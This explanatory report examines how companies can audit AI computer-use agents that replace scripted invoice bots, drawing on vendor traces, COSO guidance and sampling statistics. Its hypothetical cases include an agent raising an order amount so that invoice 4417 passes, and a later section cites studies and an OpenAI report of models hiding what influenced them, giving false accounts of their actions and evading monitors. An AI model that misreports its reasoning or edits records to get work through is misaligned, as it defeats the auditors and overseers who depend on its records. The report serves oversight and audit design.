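UiPath first treated the trace as a developer's tool. It was in a local folder and available only when somebody ran or debugged the automation from Studio, the design tool. It reached the control server over the course of three months:

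- On December 12, 2025, UiPath added an output that lets a script save or share its own traces. UiPath's *ScreenPlay release notes* (2025) mention debugging, testing and audits as uses.
- On February 5, 2026, it added a setting for when to attach traces to jobs in Orchestrator. The options in UiPath's *ScreenPlay release notes* (2026) are "On failure", "Always" and "Never".
- On March 4, it announced that traces from published automations were available in Orchestrator. UiPath now described them as useful for audits and for comparing runs.

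A company that used ScreenPlay in production in November 2025 may therefore have no traces for that month. The February setting could create the same gap today. If the agent breaks the company's rule by posting invoice 4417 but finishes without an error, "On failure" attaches nothing, so "Always" is the safer choice for an audited company.

The traces may not show everything the agent saw, although UiPath says they show what it "actually saw and did". Since December 19, 2025, ScreenPlay has also been able to extract a structured description of the elements in desktop applications, where it previously used only the image. This description might include text that isn't visible in the screenshot. The documented parts of the trace include details of the element the agent targeted, but not the full description.

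UiPath also warned that this update might change how ScreenPlay behaves. An auditor who compared the prompt before and after December 19 would see no difference, so the company needs to record the version of ScreenPlay as well.

### Invoice 4417 without a script

Suppose Lopez replaces the bot with an agent and instructs it, "Enter invoices that match their orders." She knows that the company allows a 2% difference, and she may assume that "match" covers it.

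Imagine that the company keeps its log as thin as Blue Prism recommends for a scripted bot. For invoice 4417, the log has one entry when the agent takes the invoice from the queue and one when it decides whether the invoice matches. The second entry is "Yes". With version 12 of the script, a "Yes" meant that the invoice was at most 2% over the order and that the bot went on to press "Post". With the agent, several different runs could have produced the same two entries:

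- The agent saw that the order was for $10,000, assumed that the other $250 was freight, and posted the invoice.
- It checked the supplier and the order number, and posted the invoice without looking at the order's amount.
- It found another order from the same supplier for $10,250 and posted the invoice against that one.
- It had permission to edit orders, so it raised the order to $10,250 and then posted the invoice.

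The accounting system's log would include the other order or the edit, which would identify the last two cases, but it might not be enough to tell the first two apart. That difference matters because an agent that accepts a small freight charge might still stop a $50,000 invoice against a $10,000 order, while an agent that never checks the amount would post it.

A "No" would be almost as unclear. The script sent every rejected invoice to accounts payable, but Lopez's instruction doesn't cover what to do with them. The agent might save a draft, email somebody, or skip the invoice. The supplier could then wait weeks for payment of an invoice that isn't in the accounts.

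A full trace would settle what happened. Here is an invented one for the first possibility:

| Step | On the screen | Action | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice 4417 for $10,250, order number 8830 | Opens order 8830 | "I need to check the order." |
| 2 | Order 8830, same supplier, $10,000 | Opens the entry form | "The supplier and items match. The $250 is probably freight." |
| 3 | An empty form | Types the invoice details | "Entering the invoice." |
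| 4 | The form, with $10,250 in the amount field | Clicks "Post" | "Everything matches, so I can post it." |
| 5 | A message with a document number | Reports that it has finished | "The invoice is posted." |

The auditor can see from the screen and action columns that the agent was shown the order amount and posted an invoice $50 over the company's limit. The reasoning text suggests why, but the auditor doesn't need it to show that the posting broke the rule.

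Lopez could improve the instruction by saying that the agent may post invoices up to 2% over the order and must send the rest to accounts payable. The auditor would then know what the agent should have done with 4417, but only a record of the run could show whether it did so. One good run is also weak evidence that the next will be good. Microsoft says that the same task may end differently if the screen or the timing changes, and puts the success rate of computer use at about 80% on web tasks and 35% in desktop applications. Newer models may well do better, but Lopez's company would have to measure this on its own accounting system.

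Microsoft's advice on this kind of work is also somewhat confusing. One of its sample instructions has an agent copy an invoice from a PDF into a form and submit it without confirmation, but Microsoft also lists as a limitation that the tool isn't intended for making financial transactions. Posting an invoice records an amount owed in the accounts, though it doesn't pay it, so a company should ask whether its own task counts as a financial transaction. Microsoft also suggests keeping classic RPA for predictable work on stable screens, which describes most of what the invoice bot does.

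### What the platform has to record during the run

With no script to consult afterwards, the company has to save this information while the agent works:

| What to record | Why a scripted bot's log could omit it | Microsoft's computer-use log | UiPath's ScreenPlay trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The script contained the rule | Instruction and inputs | Prompt |
| Model and version | No model chose the actions | Not in the documented list | Not in the documented list |
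| What the agent saw | The script fixed which fields the bot read | A screenshot for each step | A screenshot for each step and details of the target |
| Each action | It followed from the script and the branch | Type, coordinates and time | Type, arguments and target |
| Result of each action | The bot logged errors and any checks the developer added | Visible in later screenshots | Visible in later screenshots, plus error messages |

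The company should save the instruction as the model received it, which can differ from what the developer wrote. In December 2025, UiPath fixed a fault that affected prompts with images in Studio 2024.10 and earlier. The images appeared on the developer's screen, but ScreenPlay didn't pass them to the agent. If Lopez had pasted in a picture of the company's tolerance table, she would have thought the agent had the 2% limit, and the auditor would have thought so too after reading a copy of her prompt.

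The missing model version is the bigger gap. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an IT company's copy of a Microsoft notice, Copilot Studio began automatically moving agents from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on May 30, 2026. Companies could postpone the move once, until June 30. Microsoft warned that responses might vary afterwards, though agents' configurations would stay the same. The notice doesn't mention computer use, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models available for that tool.

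Suppose the invoice agent was part of this move. It would have handled invoice 4417 on April 14 with the old model and July's invoices with the new one, although nobody at the company had edited anything. A change history with no edits would be misleading, as it was when the accounting system's upgrade changed the meaning of the order field. An auditor who looked up April's model in the analytics could also get the wrong answer because, according to the notice, both historical and future analytics will use the new model's name.

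UiPath customers may be able to find out which model an agent used from another log. UiPath's *Viewing audit logs* describes a record of AI requests that includes the user, the model and, if the company allows it, the full input and output. Users can view the last 60 days of this record. The description covers agents and several other AI features but doesn't mention ScreenPlay, so Lopez should check that her agent's requests appear. The names in ScreenPlay's menu, such as "powered by GPT-5", may also be too general to identify the exact version, since a vendor can update a model without renaming it.

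To confirm the result, the company still needs the accounting system's document number, because a screenshot may be taken before an error message appears. A script around the agent could look up the number and store it with the invoice.

All this takes more storage than a thin log, but not an unreasonable amount. If the agent takes 15 screenshots per invoice at 200 KB each, 40,000 invoices would need 120 GB a year. Reading the screenshots takes more work than storing them, so the company also needs the amounts and document numbers as searchable fields.

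### Reasoning text as a substitute for the script

Readers can explain a bot's decisions from its script because the script produced them. The reasoning text in an agent's trace is a less reliable explanation. It may influence the model's next action, but it can also leave out what mattered or justify a choice the model would have made anyway.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out hints that influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Similarly, the invoice agent could post an invoice because of a supplier's note that reads "pre-approved by purchasing",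 but write only that the details matched.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used a task closer to checking an invoice. They asked models whether X was larger than Y, and then whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered "Yes" to both questions, or "No" to both, and gave plausible reasoning each time. Estimated rates of such rationalization ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Rates vary widely between models, which is another reason to record which model was used.

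Asking the agent afterwards isn't a reliable alternative. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the model approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model answered correctly, but when they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school, instead of the method it had used.

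*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models have much more trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. This makes reasoning text more credible for tasks such as reconciling a long invoice with three partial deliveries. The finding doesn't help much with invoice 4417, because a model can compare $10,250 with $10,000 without writing anything down.

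These experiments tested models that are well over a year old, and mostly asked them questions rather than having them work on a screen. Newer models may report their reasons more faithfully, but an auditor would need evidence of that for the model the company uses. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had given a false account of its own actions, so the platform should write the record rather than the agent.

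The auditor can still use the reasoning text to decide what to check. If the text gives the order amount as $10,250 while the screenshot shows $10,000, the agent probably misread the screen. If it mentions freight, the auditor can search for other invoices that the agent posted slightly over the limit, and Lopez can add a rule about freight to the instruction. But the auditor shouldn't conclude that a supplier's note had no effect just because the text doesn't mention it.

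## COSO's control guidance for bots in 2024 and for generative AI in 2026

When management reports that its ICFR is effective, it needs a standard to judge by. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* says the most commonly used one is a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The current version, from 2013, has 17 principles in five groups: control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring.

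COSO's principles don't prescribe any technology, so it has published papers on how to apply them to bots (December 2024) and to generative AI (February 2026). Marc Eulerich and David Wood worked on both. Under the bot guidance, auditors should be able to reproduce what a bot did, while the generative AI guidance calls only for records that let a company judge whether outputs are similar.

### Fourteen requirements for bots

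The 2024 paper takes its requirements from Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Framework of Key Internal Control and Governance Principles*. They used design science, in which researchers build something practical and test it with likely users. They worked with one Fortune 500 company to draw up rules for governing bots, then presented the rules to 84 professionals at various organizations, including internal and external auditors, chief audit executives, accountants and academics. Feedback from interviews and surveys suggested that the rules would be useful in many organizations. This is decent evidence that practitioners find the rules sensible, but it doesn't show that companies that follow them make fewer errors.

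The framework has 14 requirements in four areas:

| Area | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use a bot | Check whether existing software could do the job; check whether an existing bot could; follow the company's IT rules; use competent developers; identify bots that matter for internal controls |
| Access | Restrict access to the bot's code by job; apply password and security policies |
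| Changes | Keep an inventory of unattended bots; have a formal process for changes; restrict who can move changes into production |
| IT operations | Configure and monitor the bots' servers; manage incidents; log deviations from the schedule; back up the bots |

The first requirement could have prevented the invoice bot project if the accounting system could do the matching itself. *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, a separate interview study by the same four researchers, found that companies often use bots as a quick fix instead of repairing the underlying systems.

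Most of the 14 requirements concern the people and systems around a bot. Only the requirement on deviations from the schedule deals directly with the record of a run. To meet it, Eulerich and colleagues recommend logging start and stop times, durations, successes, failures and errors. Such a log could show that Monday's run lasted from 2:00 to 5:00 and had nine exceptions, but not which amounts the bot compared for invoice 4417.

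A short note elsewhere in the paper includes a stronger recommendation, that companies ensure everything an unattended bot does is "retraceable" and that an audit can reproduce it. To retrace invoice 4417, an auditor can read a log with few details alongside version 12 of the script. To reproduce the result, the auditor can load version 12 in a test system, give it the same invoice and order, and watch the draft go to accounts payable. The note doesn't explain how to do either, but both need little explanation when the script is fixed.

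### From reproducing a result to judging similarity

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) says it builds on the paper about bots. It contrasts the static logic of RPA with the probabilistic output of generative AI, and it counts agents as generative AI. One of its example tasks is matching supplier invoices to purchase orders, which is what the invoice bot does.

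| | Bots (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the result | Rules that a developer wrote | A model, whose output may vary |
| What to record about a run | Times, durations, successes, failures and errors | Prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, model and configuration versions, and any confidence scores |
| What to put under change control | The bot's code and settings | Prompts, models, thresholds and connections to data |
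| What the record is for | Retracing and reproducing the bot's actions | Understanding and validating outputs, and assessing their similarity |

For high-impact uses, COSO also recommends logging system messages (standing instructions to the model), parameters and plugins. It asks for documentation in proportion to the risk, so a company needn't keep all these records for an agent that sorts newsletters.

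COSO seems to have drawn up the list mainly with text in mind. When an agent operates a screen, every screenshot is an input and every click is an output, so a company that applies the list to the invoice agent should keep all 15 or so screenshots per invoice. It would also have to find a way to record the model version, which neither Microsoft nor UiPath includes in its documented list for these agents.

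COSO doesn't define similarity or say how much is enough. Two summaries of a contract can use different words and both be good. But two runs on invoice 4417 could have the same screens and amounts and almost the same clicks, except that one ends with "Post" and the other with "Save draft". Most similarity measures would rate these runs as very close, although one of them broke the company's rule. Two other runs might take 9 and 20 steps in a different order and both correctly send the draft to accounts payable. For a task like this, the company should compare the results (which invoices the agent posted, for what amount and against which order) and give less weight to the steps.

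COSO also suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to change from a simple pass or fail to tolerance ranges. That makes sense for a sales forecast, but the invoice limit is already a tolerance, so an agent that posts an invoice 2.5% over the order has failed even if it came close. A company could reasonably tolerate a low rate of such failures, but it would have to show that the rate is low.

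### When management relies on the agent

How much evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. COSO defines reliance as management depending on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. In its example of reliance, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. In its example without reliance, AI suggests the matches, and an employee repeats the matching for all the items or a sample of them, then documents the review.

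If management relies on the AI, COSO expects the evidence to meet the usual standard for internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The company should document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, resolve exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. It can keep less evidence if management does not rely on the AI.

If the invoice agent posts everything it considers to be within 2% and nobody else makes the comparison, management relies on the agent completely. If the accounting system blocks every invoice over the limit, management relies on that block instead, and the agent only enters the data.

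The words "or a sample" weaken COSO's test. If Kim repeats the match for 25 of 40,000 invoices, the company still depends on the agent for the other 39,975. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the accounting firm BDO, seems to address this problem by describing reliance as using the output "without sufficiently re-performing or independently validating" the work. That test is stricter, but it leaves open how large a sample is sufficient.

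### Why benchmarking fits agents poorly

With a scripted bot, the auditor can avoid most sampling through benchmarking, which means relying on last year's test if the general IT controls work and the control hasn't changed. The condition about general IT controls carries over to agents well enough, because a company can restrict who edits the agent's instruction, who schedules it and who knows AP-BOT's password, much as it did for the bot.

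It is much harder to show that the agent hasn't changed. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), from the consulting firm Uniqus, points out that older controls depend on systems behaving deterministically and changing through managed releases. Copilot Studio's customers didn't manage its move to a newer Claude model, and a model's name in a menu is much weaker evidence than a report of compile dates. COSO tells companies to reassess the risks before such a change takes effect, and suggests that they may need to require vendors to notify them.

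Even an unchanged agent may treat the same invoice differently on different nights. Models usually generate each word partly at random, and a slow screen or a pop-up can also change what the agent does. In its software example, the PCAOB accepted a single test of each situation because computers operate systematically. If the agent sends a $10,201 test invoice to accounts payable once, the auditor learns only that it can do so.

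The auditor also has no list of the agent's branches to test. Version 12 has one tolerance test with two branches, so a few test invoices cover most of what it can do. The agent reads the whole screen, and its choice may depend on a freight line, a supplier's note, a second order from the same supplier, or a warning message. Ten such details, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and nobody could be sure that those ten are the ones that matter.

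### What a clean sample shows

So the auditor is back to sampling, as with a clerk. Suppose the agent mishandles an over-limit invoice with probability *p*. The chance that it handles *n* independent invoices correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the auditor checks *n* invoices and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

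If Monday night was typical, with 9 of 180 invoices over the limit, the company has about 2,000 over-limit invoices a year.

| Over-limit invoices checked, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors this would allow among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 226 |
| 59 | 5.0% | About 100 |
| 299 | 1.0% | About 20 |

A bound of 0.1% would require a sample of 2,995 invoices, more than the company has in a year, so checking them all would be simpler.

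The auditor should draw this sample from the over-limit invoices. A random 25 of all 40,000 invoices would include about one over-limit invoice on average, with a 28% chance of including none. To find the over-limit invoices, the auditor has to compare the suppliers' invoices with the orders, because the agent's list of exceptions omits any it missed.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that each has the same chance of error, and that the auditor would notice every error. Selecting cases at random from the whole year meets most of these assumptions. Taking 59 invoices from one night wouldn't, because a misleading pop-up that night could have affected all of them, and the sample would provide no evidence about other nights. Running invoice 4417 through the agent 59 times wouldn't work either, because that would only measure how consistently the agent handles that invoice.

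The result also applies only to the agent that produced the sample. If the vendor changed the model on May 30, a clean sample of 59 from the spring is weak evidence about the autumn, and the auditor needs another 59 for the new model. One error in 59 would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 5.0% to 7.8%, and the auditor would need to test 93 invoices in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 5%.

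### Experiments with bots and agents on the same tasks

Two groups of researchers have run bots and agents on the same work, which gives some evidence of how much agents vary. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared a UiPath bot with Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, on three practice tasks from a website for RPA developers.

| Task | UiPath bot | Agent |
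|---|---|---|
| Copy spreadsheet data into a form whose layout keeps changing | 10 of 10 runs succeeded | 0 of 1 |
| Watch a share price and report when it falls below $70 | 10 of 10, in 54 seconds on average | 9 of 10, in 110 seconds |
| Extract data from four invoices | 10 of 10, in 20 seconds | 6 of 10, in 203 seconds |

On the first task, the agent found the right fields despite the changing layout, but its software froze before it could finish. On the second, the website showed the same prices in every run, so the agent failed once on the same task it completed nine times. The setup was unstable, so the model may not have caused the failure. On the invoices, the agent sometimes opened an office program it didn't need, which usually made the run fail.

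The samples are small, and neither difference in success rates was statistically significant. By the formula above, even the UiPath bot's ten clean runs are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. That would be alarming if the runs were the only evidence, but a reviewer can also read the bot's script.

Setting up the agent for the invoice task took about 15 minutes of writing prompts, compared with about four hours to build the bot, although two of those hours were spent learning a text-recognition tool and correcting a mistake.

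Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, tested a scripted bot and an agent on a Brazilian laboratory's web portal, from which a doctor had been downloading breast scan reports by hand. They ran both on the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The bot found all 71 reports it should have collected both times. The agent missed 5 of them in the first round and found them all in the second. Over the two rounds, the bot also downloaded 5 documents it shouldn't have, and the agent downloaded 11.

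The researchers used the bot's logs to trace its errors to a rule that picked the largest frame on the page, which was sometimes the wrong one or still loading. They corrected the rule, and these errors stopped. They couldn't explain why the agent missed five reports one week and none the next, even though they had set the model to be less random than usual, and left the question for future work. The agent switched automatically to a fallback model when the main one was unavailable, so a different model could have handled some patients. An auditor could check this if the log recorded the model's name for each patient.

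The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, which are well behind today's best models, so the error rates probably overstate how often a current agent would fail. But if a better agent mishandles 1 invoice in 500, the company still has to find out which invoice and why, with no rule to look up.

### Ways to make an agent auditable

The simplest remedy is to keep the model version fixed. COSO recommends treating models and prompts like other controlled settings, with approvals, a version history and a way to restore earlier versions. In one of its illustrative cases, a legal team notices that a vendor's update has made text recognition worse and reverses the update within 24 hours. Keeping a version fixed requires a vendor that lets customers stay on it for longer than the month that Copilot Studio allowed. The software around the model, such as ScreenPlay, has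 to stay fixed too. A fixed version reduces the sampling needed, because one sample of 59 can cover the whole year. But the agent can still vary between runs, and the auditor still has no branches to read.

A fixed rule that checks every output does more. The company could let the agent save drafts but not post them, and have a short script compare each draft with its order and post those within the limit. The auditor can read that script, test it at $10,200 and $10,201, and benchmark it next year. The agent can then fill in the form however it likes. But the rule has to cover the ways in which invoice 4417 could get through:

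| What the agent does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Assumes that the extra $250 is freight | The script compares the amounts |
| Never looks at the order's amount | The script compares the amounts |
| Uses another order for $10,250 from the same supplier | The script compares the order number with the one on the supplier's invoice |
| Raises the order to $10,250 | The agent's account has no right to edit orders |

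The script should read the amount from the supplier's invoice instead of using the one the agent typed, or it will approve a typing error. Somebody also has to count the invoices, since the script can't check a draft the agent never made.

COSO's own example of automatic posting uses a confidence threshold instead. Its reconciliation agent posts only if its confidence in a match is high enough and no policy exception applies. The AI system produces that confidence score, and KPMG (2026) notes that companies will need to validate such scores as well as logs. COSO also suggests comparing the outputs of several models. This could catch random errors, but two models might both assume that $250 is freight. Subtraction is a more reliable way to compare two numbers than asking another model.

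The most familiar remedy is to keep a person in charge of approval, but properly reviewing 40,000 invoices a year takes 667 hours at one minute each. If Kim saves time by reading only the agent's summary and clicking "Approve", the company repeats COSO's example of reliance. Reviewing only the 2,000 over-limit invoices would take about 33 hours, which is manageable, but a fixed rule should select them, because if the agent does, Kim won't see any that it misses.

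The last option is to have a model write a script, which a person reviews and the company runs as an ordinary bot. Schulz and colleagues describe earlier work in which ChatGPT located elements on web pages and wrote functions to extract the data. The functions ran locally, without the model, and worked satisfactorily on the three websites tested. A script for the invoice task would again have a version number and branches, and the auditor could use benchmarking again. The auditor can run the same five test invoices and may find the same flaws, since a model could easily write a script that doesn't handle credits or a second invoice against the same order.

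The drawback is that the bot becomes brittle again, and after each breakdown it has to wait until the model proposes a repair and somebody approves it. That may take a morning, which seems minor compared with a wrong posting in the accounts. COSO tells companies to consider whether deterministic automation would be more reliable before they use generative AI, and it probably would be for entering invoices under a 2% rule.

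A script can't do everything a company might want from an agent, such as reading a supplier's email to see whether it explains the extra $250. But the script can call a model for that step and do the rest itself, so the auditor needs to sample only the emails. *ProAgent* (2023) was an early proposal to bring language models into RPA, and *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how many established automation platforms now let users call an agent from inside a workflow. Schulz and colleagues took a partly similar approach with their agent, which navigated the portal by itself but left filtering, downloading and checking for duplicates to fixed code.

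### What audit firms and regulators expect

The large audit firms accept that companies will use agents in financial reporting, and mostly offer questions for management to answer. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) recommends treating agents as privileged users, with as little access as possible, traceable actions, and a way for people to stop them. It warns that shared accounts weaken the audit trail, as they already did with bots. It also warns that an agent may combine duties once held by different people, and that if several agents use the same model, one flaw can affect them all.

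KPMG also warns that when a company uses an agent built into its accounting system, the standard reports from the vendor's auditor may not cover the risks specific to agents, though companies rely on such reports for other general controls. It says vendors' AI certifications generally don't address the risks that matter for ICFR either.

Deloitte expects a move from point-in-time assurance to continuous monitoring, because "set-and-forget" doesn't work for generative AI. It suggests tracking the number and size of transactions and how often people override the AI. Such monitoring can find errors late. In another of COSO's examples, an AI process stops recording a monthly expense after a supplier switches to quarterly bills. The accountants notice at the end of the month, but the error delays the close and contributes to an adjustment the month after. The invoice agent's postings of $10,250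 would be even harder to spot in monthly totals.

Financial Executives International (FEI), one of COSO's sponsors, published a framework for AI in internal control over financial reporting in June 2026. According to FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?*, the framework focuses on testable outcomes rather than the AI's inner workings. It recommends human oversight, performance testing, comparison of several models, and data analytics. This approach is sensible because nobody can read a model as they would a script, but a company that tests outcomes must accept the statistical limits of sampling unless it can check every case by rule.

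Regulators have added little so far. Soyoung Ho reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that SEC staff may put together reminders about the appropriate use of AI but don't plan detailed guidance for now. In November 2025, PCAOB member Christina Ho said that technology "is not waiting on us", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The PCAOB got new leadership in early 2026 and asked the public what it should work on. Dozens of letters put AI near the top of the list, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

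Auditors currently have to decide for themselves whether an agent can meet conditions that the PCAOB wrote for ordinary software in 2007. Deloitte advises companies to agree with their auditors early on what evidence will be enough. Copilot Studio deletes detailed logs after seven days by default, so a company that first asks in January may learn too late that it needed the log for invoice 4417.
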